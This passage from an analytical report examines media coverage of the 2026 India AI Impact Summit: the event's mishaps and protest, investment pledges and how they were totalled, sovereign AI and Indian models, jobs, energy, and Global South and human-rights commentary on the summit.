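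The incident damaged the official message more than the queues did. Any large event can have queues, but this university had presented a bought Chinese product under an Indian name while the government was promoting India as a country that builds its own AI. The incident had almost nothing to do with safety. It also revealed little about Indian research, because one university's false claim is not evidence about the work on the other stands.

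### The photograph

After his speech on 19 February, Modi called 13 technology executives onto the stage to mark a commitment to "inclusive and multilingual" AI, the Associated Press reported in Fortune (2026). He took the hands of Altman and Pichai, who stood on either side of him, and gestured for the whole line to raise their arms. Altman and Amodei, who were next to each other, held their other neighbours' hands but raised their fists instead of holding each other's. The two former OpenAI colleagues now run competing companies. Altman later said he had been "confused" about what to do, according to *Here's Why Sam Altman & Dario Amodei Refused To Hold Hands* (Mukesh, 2026).

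The Altman-Amodei hand-holding snub at the summit photo op was the week's most comic story, and news agencies presented it that way. AFP's version, which the South African channel eNCA ran as *Summit photo op fails to unite AI startup rivals*, began "Tech bro rivalry is real". Bloomberg's, in Bloomberg Law's *Altman-Amodei Hand-Holding Snub Goes Viral at India AI Event* (2026), began "Once a rival, always a rival". The Indian agency PTI reported the awkwardness just as plainly in NewsDrum's *Rivalry on stage* (2026). Other Indian reports from that day kept to the official programme. IANS's *PM Modi clocks hectic, action-packed day at India AI Impact Summit* listed the prime minister's appointments in order, and ANI's report on the leaders' photograph mostly listed who was in it.

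Some reports mentioned the pledge that had brought the executives on stage. The Associated Press put it in the first sentence, and Mukesh's article for The Free Press Journal opened with nearly the same sentence. AFP and Bloomberg began with the rivalry, and the occasion for the photograph was described as a "photo opportunity".

Axios (2026) took the incident more seriously, describing the snub as a sign of growing competition between the two companies. It also said the summit continued a shift towards business and away from safety. A reporter could have used the photograph to explain why competition between AI companies worries people concerned about catastrophic risk, but treating it as a quarrel between two men was easier and made a better caption.

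### The protest

On Friday 20 February, around 12.30 p.m., about a dozen members of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party, staged a protest in one of the exhibition halls. They had got in by registering online, according to Deccan Herald's *Youth Congress workers arrested for staging shirtless protest at AI Impact Summit* (2026). They took off their shirts and carried T-shirts with slogans against Modi and an interim trade agreement with the United States.

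Reports from that day differ on how many people the police held. The Week's *Why Youth Congress members staged a topless protest* (2026) reported about 10 detentions, while ThePrint's *Youth Congress shirtless at AI summit* reported four arrests. Both may be right, since the police can detain people without arresting them. A court sent the four to police custody for five days. The Hitavada's *IYC chief Chib arrested for AI Summit protest* (2026) reported that on 24 February the police also arrested the organisation's president, Uday Bhanu Chib, as the alleged mastermind, and added rioting charges against him and seven others.

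Modi's party, the BJP, called the protest "anti-national" and accused Congress of trying to tarnish India's image, according to Outlook India's *Youth Congress Stages Shirtless Protest At AI Summit; BJP Leaders React*. Congress called the arrests the murder of democracy. Mayawati, who leads another opposition party, also criticised the protesters, The Tribune reported. The BJP's complaint depended on treating the summit as a symbol of the nation, as the government had done all week. The dispute kept the summit in Indian headlines for days after it closed, but the coverage was about sedition and civil liberties rather than AI.

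### What the mishaps crowded out

Proving that coverage of a mishap displaced another subject would require knowing what the outlet would have published otherwise. A weaker test is to check what else an article covered. The table shows the results for five reports from different days, which are too few to represent the coverage as a whole.

| Report | Mishaps and controversies | Development and inclusion | Dangers of AI |
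| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Express Tribune (Reuters), 16 February | Nearly the whole article | A short passage on the voices of developing nations | None |
| Hubenko and Kapoor, 16 February | One section | A ministry quotation about serving "the many" | The headline and one section, on deepfakes, children and jobs |
| LatestLY (ANI), 19 February | None | Barely present | Modi's comparison with nuclear power |
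| Jett and Perlo, 20 February | Part of the headline and several paragraphs | The main theme | A few sentences on how the summits' idea of safety had widened |
| Nolan, 23 February | The headline and most of the article | One paragraph | The name of a safety report, without its findings |

The mishaps made the development message less prominent, most clearly in the Reuters story, but did not always remove it. Jett and Perlo put "chaos" in the headline but spent most of their article on India's attempt to offer other countries a path between Washington and Beijing.

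Catastrophic risk, by contrast, was scarce even in reports that mentioned no mishaps. ANI's report leaves out the queues, the robot and the protest, yet it comes close to the subject only in one line from Modi's speech. DW covered both the disorder and AI's dangers, but it chose dangers that already have victims, such as the women and children in sexualised images from Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. So the mishaps can't be the main reason that loss of control and mass death were missing from these articles.

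They did get in the way at least once. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, was due to speak about it at the Canadian Embassy. Road closures for VIPs delayed him by 45 minutes, and he addressed the audience over a blurry video link. Nolan opened her article with this scene. It is a good opening, but she never reported what Bengio said about AI. Fortune's readers could find the subject in her article on the declaration, which covered the complaint that governments had left out loss of control.

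Most critics that week objected to the summit's organisation and did not question its purpose. Nolan credited the organisers with the declaration and the investment pledges before writing that the execution "descended into farce". Kharge and the locked-out exhibitors wanted the same summit to be run better. Attendees also told Nolan that a "VIP culture" made them feel like third-class citizens. That complaint concerned the summit's purpose as well as its organisation, since it is a more serious charge against a meeting about inclusion than against a trade fair. The aim of inclusion also contributed to the crowding, because the organisers had opened the summit to far more people than the hundred or so at Bletchley.

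Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, was concerned about corporate accountability rather than the queues. She told DW that the companies' promises at earlier summits had mostly let them "grade their own homework", and doubted that leaders in Delhi would do anything serious to hold them to account.

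## Business reporting on investment, Indian models and jobs

The biggest numbers in the week's business reporting were investment pledges, the largest of which came from two Indian conglomerates. On 17 February the Adani Group, whose businesses include ports and power stations, said it would spend $100 billion on data centres by 2035. Two days later Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of Reliance Industries, said that Reliance and its telecom arm, Jio, would invest ten trillion rupees, about $110 billion, over seven years.

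The big American commitments were older, as Roy (2026) reported in the Associated Press story *India cobbles together $200 billion-plus for data-center investment*. The table combines these with Nandan Mandayam's list of deals for Reuters and the government's own list, which Rediff's *AI Summit* (2026) reported.

| Investor | Amount and period | Purpose | First announced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
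| Reliance and Jio | $110 billion over seven years | AI and data infrastructure | Summit week |
| Adani Group | $100 billion by 2035 | Data centres that run on renewable power | Summit week |
| Amazon | $35 billion by 2030 | Expansion in India, with a focus on AI | Before the summit |
| Microsoft | $17.5 billion over four years | Cloud and AI infrastructure | December 2025 |
| Google | $15 billion over five years | An AI hub in the port city of Visakhapatnam | October 2025 |
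| Lightspeed | $10 billion | Venture capital | Summit week |
| General Catalyst | $5 billion over five years | Venture capital | Summit week |
| Yotta | More than $2 billion | A computing hub with Nvidia chips | Summit week |

Microsoft also said during the summit that it was "on pace" to invest $50 billion across the whole Global South by 2030. The wording suggests it was reporting progress on existing plans. Outlook Business' *Ambani, Adani Pledge $210 Bn For India's AI Push* nevertheless listed the sum as a "commitment" among the major investments announced at the summit.

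Some of the week's deals were firmer than others. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), which exports IT services, had signed up OpenAI as a data-centre customer, while the engineering company Larsen & Toubro had only a "proposed" venture with the chipmaker Nvidia. Adani Enterprises filed its pledge with the stock exchanges as *Adani Commits USD 100 Bn to Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), but the filing gives no yearly budget or source of funds. The company also expected its spending to "catalyse" another $150 billion in supporting industries. Mandayam's list and several Indian reports put that figure right beside the pledge, although it is a forecast.

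### What the $240 billion adds together

On 2 March the government announced that the summit had produced $240 billion in investment commitments. It had added Reliance's $110 billion, Adani's $100 billion, Google's $15 billion, Lightspeed's $10 billion and General Catalyst's $5 billion. The arithmetic is correct, but the total is less impressive once one looks at the parts:

- Google had announced its $15 billion four months earlier. Without it, the total is $225 billion.
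- Lightspeed and General Catalyst are venture capital firms, which mostly buy stakes in young companies. Without them, the total is $210 billion, all of it from Reliance and Adani.
- Adani's plan includes the Visakhapatnam campus that it is developing with Google. If both companies counted the cost of that campus, the government counted some of the money twice. Adani's filing has no breakdown that would settle the matter.
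- Ambani said that construction of his data centres had already started, so his $110 billion may include spending that Reliance had planned before the summit.

The pledges also cover different periods. Spread evenly, Reliance's comes to about $16 billion a year until 2032 and Adani's to about $10 billion a year until 2035, or roughly $51 billion together in the first two years. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of the summit, expected up to $200 billion in investment over the next two years, according to Outlook Business' *$200 Bn Investment Planned Across Five AI Layers*. The two largest pledges would supply about a quarter of that.

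Vaishnaw's $200 billion also differed from the government's later figure. Roy described it as investment "in the pipeline" and included the earlier Google, Microsoft and Amazon commitments, which make up $67.5 billion, or a third of the total. The March list leaves out Microsoft and Amazon. In between, on 20 February, Vaishnaw said that infrastructure pledges alone had passed $250 billion. The infrastructure items on the March list come to $225 billion, so he had either counted deals that the government later dropped or rounded up.

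### How outlets reported the totals

Roy wrote in the opening sentence that India was "hoping to garner" as much as $200 billion, and the headline in Fortune described the country as cobbling it together. Three days later, Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit draws $250 billion in infrastructure pledges* (2026) attributed the $250 billion to the minister in its headline but stated without attribution in its opening that the summit "has secured" the commitments. Reuters attributed the figure to Vaishnaw throughout *Tech giants pledge investments worth billions of dollars to India* (2026), a script for a video report, and ended with the overcrowding.

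The news agencies were not always more careful. Mandayam's list has Adani spending its $100 billion "through 2030" in a heading but by 2035 in the sentence below, and the earlier date would double the annual spending.

The differences were larger in reports on Ambani's speech. Mandayam gave the pledge one sentence, with the amount, the period and the purpose. Outlook Business' *Jio With Reliance to Invest ₹10 Lakh Cr Over 7 Years* added Ambani's assurance that this was "patient, disciplined nation-building capital" and not speculation. FinTech BizNews' *AI Is Akshaya Patra, RIL To Invest Rs10 Tn* (2026) called the speech inspirational and printed all of it. (The Akshaya Patra is a vessel in the Mahabharata that never runs out of food.)

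Ambani also said that India "cannot afford to rent intelligence". *Big Tech Writes Big Cheques at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, includes a version of this line without attribution: India "does not seek to lease intelligence". So foreign business publications could also adopt an Indian company's message.

The clearest information subsidy was an Adani Group press release on the Indian news site LatestLY. Its advertorial disclaimer appeared at the bottom, after the text about sovereignty and green power.

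Some outlets in both countries compared the Indian pledges with American spending. Jett and Perlo set the $210 billion from Reliance and Adani against the more than $630 billion that American technology giants were expected to spend. The Indian trade site CIOL repeated the official list but added analysts' point that the domestic pledges fell well short of American companies' AI spending "this year". That comparison understates the gap, because the Indian pledges cover nearly a decade and the American spending covers a single year. If the $630 billion is also an annual figure, Reliance and Adani together would spend about 4 percent as much per year.

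### Shared computing and Indian models

Much of the economic coverage used the phrase "sovereign AI", which means AI models, data and computing capacity that a country controls. The government's main contribution was subsidised computing. Vaishnaw told Roy that India already had a shared facility with more than 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most large AI models. Start-ups, researchers and public institutions could use them without heavy upfront costs. In March the government promised another 20,000 "in the coming weeks".

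The number of chips is a poor measure of access, because it does not show who gets time on them, at what price or after how long a wait. The Indian start-up Sarvam AI trained its new models on more than 4,096 H100 chips, according to NVIDIA. That is about a tenth of the number in the national pool, so a few developers working at this scale could occupy much of it.

Sarvam unveiled two language models at the summit, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training). Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026) described them as open source on 18 February, when this was apparently still a plan. Sarvam officially released them as promised on 6 March, about two weeks after the summit, according to Open Source For You's *Sarvam Releases 30B And 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0* (2026). Developers could then download the weights,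 the finished set of parameters, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software.

Outsiders could not test Sarvam's claims themselves until the company published the weights, so during the summit reporters had only its own results to go on. Business Today reported that Sarvam considered the larger model equal to other frontier systems "of comparable size", which leaves open whether bigger models are much better. Sarvam's chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, said the model beat Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's lighter models, in Indian languages, according to ETV Bharat's *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models*.

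In *Sarvam-105B-FP8*, its description of the model on the sharing site Hugging Face, Sarvam AI claims that the model performs best for its size across 22 Indian languages. If that is right, the model could be useful to somebody who speaks only Odia, even if it is worse than American models at mathematics. This is the most concrete form of the development argument, and it does not require India to have the world's strongest model.

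Such a model can be "sovereign" in how it is run and still depend on foreign suppliers for its development. Nobody abroad can switch off a copy of Sarvam's weights on an Indian server. But CIOL's *Sarvam launches open-weight AI models built for multilingual India* reported that the company needed Nvidia's chips to make them and had technical support from Nvidia. A foreign government could therefore delay the next model by restricting chip exports. At the summit, Rishi Bal, the chief executive of BharatGen, another Indian developer, called BharatGen "a truly sovereign AI initiative" immediately after saying he was delighted to be launching a 17-billion-parameter model and working in partnership with Nvidia.

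### Foreign companies in the sovereign plan

Open Source For You described the purpose of India's sovereign AI programme as reducing dependence on foreign providers "such as OpenAI and Anthropic". In the same week that Sarvam unveiled its models, one of India's best-known companies became OpenAI's landlord. The agreement between OpenAI and the Tata Group, which owns TCS, starts with 100 megawatts of computing capacity and could grow to 1,000, according to BOOM's *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit*. (Companies usually state the size of a data centre by the electricity it can draw.)

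The government accurately described the deal as a partnership "to scale AI-ready data centres", but that description makes it easy to miss that OpenAI, as the customer, gets to use the computers. Tata gets a large tenant, and Indian users may benefit if OpenAI serves them from nearby, but renting a data centre to an American company does not give Indian start-ups any chips.

Adani's plan has a similar tension. Jeet Adani, an executive director of the group, said India must build its own AI infrastructure rather than rely on imports, Outlook Business reported. Yet the group wrote in its filing that partnerships with Google and Microsoft "anchor" the plan. Adani promised to reserve a "significant portion" of its GPU capacity for Indian start-ups and researchers, but gave no percentage or price.

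Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said that a country is sovereign in AI if it owns "best-in-class technology" and uses it to benefit its people. BOOM's reporter took this to mean American technology. On that reading, a country could rely on foreign technology and still be sovereign. India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on strategic technologies and critical minerals, Shaastra reported. A government can reasonably prefer dependable foreign suppliers to an expensive attempt to make everything at home, but much of the summit coverage described this as independence when it is a policy of choosing whom to depend on.

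### Jobs

India's software and outsourcing companies employ millions of people to write code, answer calls and process paperwork for clients abroad. Vinod Khosla, a billionaire American investor, predicted that AI would eliminate these jobs within five years, and said that India's young people should export AI services instead. Entrepreneur India's *India to See Over $200 Billion in AI Investments* gave this forecast only two sentences, between a passage on start-up funding and one on government policy, though millions of people would lose their jobs if he were right.

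Ambani took the opposite position and promised to "prove that AI does not take away jobs". He said in the speech that AI would create new skilled work, but gave no evidence. Both men had commercial interests at stake, since Khosla invests in technology companies and Ambani was announcing an AI business. Even if AI does create skilled jobs, the people who lose call-centre jobs may not be the ones hired to run data centres.

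Roy gave the subject more attention. He reported worldwide concern about white-collar jobs and described the government's response as a bet on retraining through universities, skills programmes and online courses. "Bet" was a useful word because nobody could yet know whether retraining would work fast enough.

Roy's article is also a good example of criticism unrelated to catastrophic risk. He mentioned lost jobs, the concentration of computing power in a few rich countries and companies, misinformation, and the difficulty of putting safeguards on AI in health care and finance, but not mass death or loss of human control. BOOM was harsher. It dismissed the summit's results with the line "what remains is capex" (capital expenditure) and asked what protection a worker would have when a job disappeared. Its article mentions loss of control only when repeating Mark Brakel's complaint that governments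 had left it out of the official outcome.

Other criticism was purely commercial. A month after the summit, Outlook Business' *AI Summit 2026* praised "pockets of spark", including three start-ups' new models, but complained that India had shown no technological breakthrough with global effects. This is nearly the opposite of a frontier-safety concern, because the magazine wanted Indian companies to be closer to the frontier.

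### Electricity and water

Data centres need power day and night, and many use water for cooling. On power, Ambani cited a surplus of up to 10 gigawatts of green power. Adani pointed to a renewable energy project at Khavda, in the western state of Gujarat, where more than 10 of the planned 30 gigawatts are already running. The group also committed a separate $55 billion to renewable energy, including a very large battery system. The batteries matter because solar panels produce nothing at night, so a project's maximum output overstates what it can supply around the clock.

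An essay in the collection edited by Singh and colleagues addresses the problem more directly than the announcements did. It weighs India's wish for its own computing capacity against limits on water, energy and the electricity grid. It argues that the government should impose sustainability conditions now, because changing the data centres later would be harder. The advice was timely because most of the pledged data centres had not yet been built.

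In June Reliance agreed to build a 168-megawatt data centre for Meta in Jamnagar, Gujarat, and to cool it with desalinated seawater, according to The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026). This would spare local fresh water, though desalination takes energy. The article consists almost entirely of the companies' joint statement.

### What Reliance had built by late 2026

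Reliance's pledge is the easiest to check, because Ambani gave it an early milestone. He told the summit that more than 120 megawatts of capacity at Jamnagar would come online in the second half of 2026. At the company's annual meeting in June, he repeated that the first 120 megawatts would be ready by the end of the year. The Free Press Journal put the promise in its headline (Yadav, 2026, *Reliance AGM 2026*).

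By the autumn the company's account had changed. On 30 October an analyst asked where Reliance would spend its money over the next year. V. Srikanth, who had presented the group's results, replied that 44 megawatts would be finished in "the next four to six months", or between the end of February and the end of April 2027. He said Reliance was thinking about another 120 megawatts, but "that will take some time" (Reliance Industries, *Webcast & Transcript*, 2026).

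Srikanth did not name the site of the 44 megawatts, so it is just possible that he left out capacity at Jamnagar that was nearly ready. The more natural reading is that Reliance will miss its 2026 target and that the first stage will be about a third of the size Ambani promised.

Reliance's capital expenditure on all its businesses, from oil refineries to supermarkets, was $15.2 billion in the financial year that ended in March 2026. Its pledge to spend $110 billion on AI over seven years averages slightly more than that per year. To keep the pledge, Reliance would have to roughly double its investment or cut deeply elsewhere. In October, eight months after the speech, Srikanth described capital expenditure as "almost flat" compared with recent quarters, and the $110 billion was not yet visible in the accounts. A seven-year programme can start slowly, though, and Jio's falling spending on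 its 5G network was freeing some money.

Some of what Reliance is building will also serve foreign companies. The Jamnagar centre for Meta is due within two years, and the joint statement said it would support Meta's "global infrastructure". Srikanth separately mentioned a project, probably the same one, for a hyperscaler (a company that runs computing on an enormous scale). Reliance will supply the building, electricity and telecom links, and the customer will pay for the GPUs. In June Ambani was still calling Jamnagar the home of India's "sovereign AI backbone", which was to start with Nvidia chips.

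## Commentary on inclusion and the Global South

Much of the commentary was about who would gain from the new data centres and models, which the investment announcements did not settle. Most of the commentators worked for think tanks, campaign groups, universities or the Indian government, and several had organised events around the summit.

### The case for putting development first

Supporters of the development frame argued roughly as follows:

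1. Rich countries get most of the benefits of AI and control most of what it takes to build it.
2. Earlier summits gave poorer countries little say.
3. Going without AI is itself a harm, because it leaves people poorer or sicker than they need to be.
4. An international AI summit should therefore give access and development a central place.

Unequal use of AI is the easiest part of the inclusion argument to support. In an opinion article in the South African press, Phapano Phasha, chair of the Centre for Alternative Political and Economic Thought, cited a Microsoft report's estimate that AI use is about twice as high in the Global North as in the Global South (Phasha, 2026, *A Turning Point for Global South Innovation?*). Kushang Mishra, a doctoral student in sociology at the University of Auckland, wrote that adoption is also twice as fast in the North (Mishra, 2026, *India's AI summit contradictions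 could undermine its credibility*). If both figures are right, the gap in use is widening.

The complaint about earlier summits is also largely correct. In *Global South voices can shape artificial intelligence agenda*, published in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, Adarsh Swaika (2026) pointed out that fewer than 30 governments took part at Bletchley, few of them African. Swaika had helped to convene a preparatory forum in Nairobi. According to Singh and colleagues, only ten countries and the European Union endorsed the Seoul declaration; India, Brazil and South Africa did not.

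Wider membership does not guarantee better results. Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* called Bletchley "undoubtedly an exclusive affair" but still judged that it came closest to winning concrete government commitments with real requirements for companies. *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty and cooperation* (2026), from the African think tank Research ICT Africa, credits New Delhi with a more representative group of signatories but calls its governance commitments "minimal and operationally thin".

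For Indian officials, the most urgent claim was that lack of access is a harm. S. Krishnan of the IT ministry said in a speech quoted by the Atlantic Council that AI was probably the last opportunity for countries of the Global South to truly grow. But lack of access is a harm only if the tools work. A farmer loses nothing by being unable to use a chatbot that gives bad advice. Iqbal Dhaliwal, who directs the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab, a network that tests anti-poverty programmes, told the development news site Devex that without measurement nobody knows which technologies help and which do damage. The site's article, *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* (Devex, 2026), also describes FarmerChat, an assistant that gives smallholders spoken advice in 15 languages.

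Even if all three premises are true, they show only that development belongs on the agenda, not that severe risks deserve less room. To reach that conclusion, a supporter would also have to argue that summits have limited attention and that the risks are small or well handled elsewhere. The columnist Sanbeer Singh Ranhotra (2026), in *India AI Summit*, added a different premise, that the countries with the most to gain or lose from AI are the "most qualified" to shape it. A large stake is a good reason for a country to be heard, but it does not give that country the expertise to test models.

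### Whether India speaks for poorer countries

The most detailed complaint about India as a representative of the Global South came from Uganda. In *India AI Impact Summit*, written for CIPESA, a group that works on internet policy in East and Southern Africa, Lillian Nalwoga said that African voices were largely absent from high-level sessions. By her count, only two African countries, Mauritius and Seychelles, sent their heads of state, and four others sent ministers. Her count of heads of state may be too high, since the Indian foreign ministry listed Seychelles as sending its vice-president. Only 11 African countries endorsed the declaration.

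Swaika had predicted representatives from more than 40 African countries, the most at any global AI summit, and about 150 participants from Kenya alone. That turnout would be consistent with the low number of endorsements if most countries sent officials or entrepreneurs but few sent anyone who could sign. Nalwoga thought the low number pointed to poor consultation or an agenda that did not match African priorities. She also mentioned African governments' limited money for policy meetings and weak coordination, and ministries may also have been short of staff.

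Mishra also contrasted India's policy with that of Brazil, which signed an agreement with India at the summit. He wrote that Brazil wants rights-based regulation and clear obligations for big technology companies, whereas India treats the same companies as essential infrastructure. He thought India had missed an opportunity to build an alliance of poorer countries when it joined the US-led Pax Silica initiative, but he accepted that a government seeking strategic autonomy has to work with many partners.

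*India must shed global south myth for AI Summit's success* (The Hans India, 2026), an Indian newspaper editorial published on the eve of the summit, agreed that the interests diverge and welcomed the divergence. It called "global south" a relic of the non-aligned movement, in which newly independent states kept their distance from both sides in the Cold War. It argued that India should join the most advanced innovation networks and worry less about solidarity.

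The AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact*, an essay written a month before the summit, objects to treating the Global South as a single political subject. India, Rwanda, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates compete for the same investment, and India sells software platforms to other countries in the group. China also rivals India as a spokesman for the Global South. Delegates at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July made much the same case for equal access, according to the South China Morning Post report *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access to avoid digital divide* (Chen, 2026).

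One reply is that India can be useful to other countries without representing them. The Secretariat's *Africa's Vision For AI Adoption Is Marred By Structural Challenges*, an article from an Indian policy site, recommends India's low-cost, large-scale digital public services as a source of lessons for Africa. Jimeh Saleh, a Nigerian delegate, wrote in allAfrica's *Nigeria's Ai Readiness and Insights From India's Seven Chakras* that India's rural development department had solved a problem that Nigeria has yet to solve. This is a good defence of the exhibition, but it gives less support to the claim that India amplifies the voice of the Global South, because that claim is about who speaks.

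### Access on whose terms

"Inclusion" can also mean more customers for foreign companies. The AI Now Institute argued that governments across the Global South were "advertising their populations as a path to scale for AI companies", and asked whether support for more languages would help local developers or mainly widen the market for American chatbots. It cited India's payment system as a warning. The government promoted the system as public infrastructure and an alternative to Big Tech, but Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe now dominate it.

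*AI Impact Summit* (2026), a column by the Latin American digital-rights group Derechos Digitales, whose members attended, describes a similar contradiction in which governments spoke of sovereignty while adopting models whose design and conditions of use they did not control. President Macron made a related point from the stage when, according to Devex, he warned countries against becoming mere data mines for foreign companies.

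Indian writers differed on whether being a "back office" was good for India. The Hans India used the term as praise, writing that if China is the world's factory, India is the world's back office. In October, the Hindi newspaper Patrika (2026) asked whether India would own the technology or end up as merely a "digital back office" that hosts computers for foreign firms.

Some who replied accepted dependence and proposed ways to improve its terms. Lacina Koné, the head of Smart Africa, an intergovernmental body, told Devex that no African country could provide the computing power, talent and funding alone. He wanted countries to cooperate on the foundations and compete on performance. An essay in the collection by Singh and colleagues argues that India should give up on a "sovereignty moonshot" and build up industries that others need, such as processor packaging and testing, so that it has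 something to bargain with. Priya Vora, chief executive of the Digital Impact Alliance, thought the debate focused too much on supply. She said computing power would not matter "unless you're pointing AI at real problems to solve".

Countries in the Global South can benefit from being a market for AI. The arrangement becomes a bad one when they cannot leave it, which depends on who holds the data, what the contract costs after the free trial and whether another supplier exists. Hardly any of the commentary discussed these details.

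### Severe risks in countries that build no frontier models

A country that doesn't build frontier models can still suffer if one of them helps someone make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. The Brookings article *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* argues that such countries may fare worst because they have fewer resources to absorb a systemic shock. It calls safety a condition of lasting innovation, whereas others had treated it as a burden.

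This objection is more fundamental than the other two, which concern who benefits from AI. It starts from the same concern for the poor as the development argument but uses it to criticize the agenda. If a pandemic would kill more people where hospitals are scarce, then inclusion requires attention to pandemics.

An analysis in The Goan, an Indian regional newspaper, pointed out that calls for a slowdown look different from New Delhi or Nairobi. The leading laboratories are in a few rich countries and a slowdown would keep them ahead, so "precaution can resemble entrenchment." That is a fair worry about a moratorium, but it does not make the danger any smaller. It also applies much less to a requirement to test models before release, which would fall mainly on the leading companies.

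Research ICT Africa complained that global safety discussions concentrate on frontier risks and ignore harms that are already common in Africa, such as AI-enabled hate, discrimination and damage to elections. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a British university group, proposed a compromise in *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries*. It suggested a review of benefits and risks like the *International AI Safety Report*, but led by people from poorer countries and focused on local concerns. Its examples of neglected risks were disinformation, biometric surveillance and exploitative data labelling, so the review might well leave catastrophic risks to other reports.

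A few people at the summit rejected the choice between access and safety. Urvashi Aneja, founder of the research group Digital Futures Lab, launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI there. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), she said that weak institutions and deep inequality increased both the opportunities and the risks of AI. *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, from India's National e-Governance Division, described a session on how developing economies could shape safety standards together rather than remain "rule-takers". On this view, poorer countries lack a say in safety policy as well as access to chips, so this position is the easiest to reconcile with that of the organisers.

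### Surveillance, welfare and labour

Human rights groups criticised the summit out of concern about what governments and companies already do with AI. This concern belongs to neither the development frame nor the catastrophic-risk frame.

Five days before the opening, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate and the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, published a joint report on AI in India. Their announcement, *AI-Enabled Hate and Repression as India Hosts AI Impact Summit 2026* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026), lists several cases:

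- The Assam branch of Modi's party posted an AI-generated video of the state's chief minister shooting at two visibly Muslim men, with the title "No Mercy".
- Police in several states use facial recognition and software that predicts crime, without independent oversight or a judge's permission.
- The chief minister of Maharashtra announced a tool that would analyse people's speech to detect alleged Bangladeshi immigrants and Rohingya refugees. Experts warned that it would put Bengali-speaking Muslims and poor migrant workers at risk.

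The Wire's *Ahead of India's AI Impact Summit 2026, a report flags use of AI for hate, surveillance* says the party deleted the video after widespread criticism. The article shows that at least one Indian outlet covered the findings before the summit opened. The groups called their report a bird's-eye overview, so it documents cases without establishing how common they are.

Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments and technology companies* (2026) draws on the organisation's earlier investigations, one of which found that an automated system in the southern state of Telangana had excluded thousands of people from help with food, income and housing. This case is particularly awkward for the development frame, which presented AI in public services as a benefit.

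Labour had less prominence in the commentary. The AI Now Institute mentioned the workers in poorer countries who label data, moderate content and sometimes pretend to be an AI system. The Institute for Human Rights and Business wrote in *India AI Summit* that these workers' conditions, along with job losses and exclusion from welfare, were marginal or absent in more than 500 sessions. Apar Gupta, the lawyer who founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, wrote in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* that on his way to court he saw boys painting the railings on the road to the venue with their bare hands (Gupta, 2026).

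The government set out its general position before these complaints, in its guidelines of November 2025. It favours innovation over restraint, and accepts that vulnerable groups need protection but prefers voluntary measures. The two groups replied that people harmed by AI must then collect the evidence themselves, from systems that nobody has to open to inspection. One search found no direct official response to their report, which is weak evidence that there was none.

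Most of these critics were also unsympathetic to the Bletchley agenda. The AI Now Institute complained that earlier summits had addressed "a narrow band of future-looking risks", and Amnesty asked for binding law on human rights but did not mention loss of control. An article that quotes them may be very critical of the summit without mentioning frontier safety.

### Civil society at the summit

Amnesty said that strong engagement with civil society was "woefully absent from the start". People who ran events in New Delhi gave a more mixed account. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) credited India with admitting the public and including civil-society sessions in the main programme. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues work for the Global Network Initiative, a human rights coalition that includes technology companies, and for a research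 centre at National Law University Delhi. Their own event drew more than 400 people.

They wrote that campaigners received many more invitations to speak but still had little part in setting the agenda. The organisers kept civil society out on the day of Modi's speech, when the heads of government and chief executives attended, and the sessions had little connection with the official decisions. This criticism is better supported than Amnesty's because it comes from people who were admitted to the summit.

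Gupta tried to measure who controlled the programme by looking at who organised 793 public events. He found that government bodies helped organise about 40 percent and multinational companies and industry associations about 35 percent, leaving roughly a quarter for everyone else. In what he called a rough keyword analysis, he also found that words such as "growth" and "innovation" were very common, while "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of high-level plenaries. Titles are a poor guide to what panellists say, which weakens the keyword analysis but not the figures on organisers.

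The summit's timing and room assignments also mattered for inclusion. In the Brookings commentary *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) repeated an observation by Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, that the dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. The only all-women panel, on which Nelson spoke, was the last session of the last day and was held in a distant room.

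Almost anyone could register for the summit, and an estimated 50,000 people were at the main venue, many of them looking for work or funding. As a side effect, some of the best conversations had moved to invitation-only dinners in nearby hotels, according to delegates who spoke to Devex.

The closest thing to an official answer on participation came before the event, when AI Spectrum India's *India positions itself as global AI bridge ahead of India AI Impact Summit 2026* reported that the themes had emerged from months of consultation with more than 500 organisations and from comments on a government website. The number of organisations consulted doesn't show whether the consultation changed anything in the programme.

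### Guterres on access and funding

At the opening ceremony on 19 February, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). It would pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems" in developing countries, many of which would otherwise be "logged out of the AI age". He did not say who should contribute. UN India's *UN chief concludes four-day India visit after AI Impact Summit address* says he "renewed" the proposal, so it was not new.

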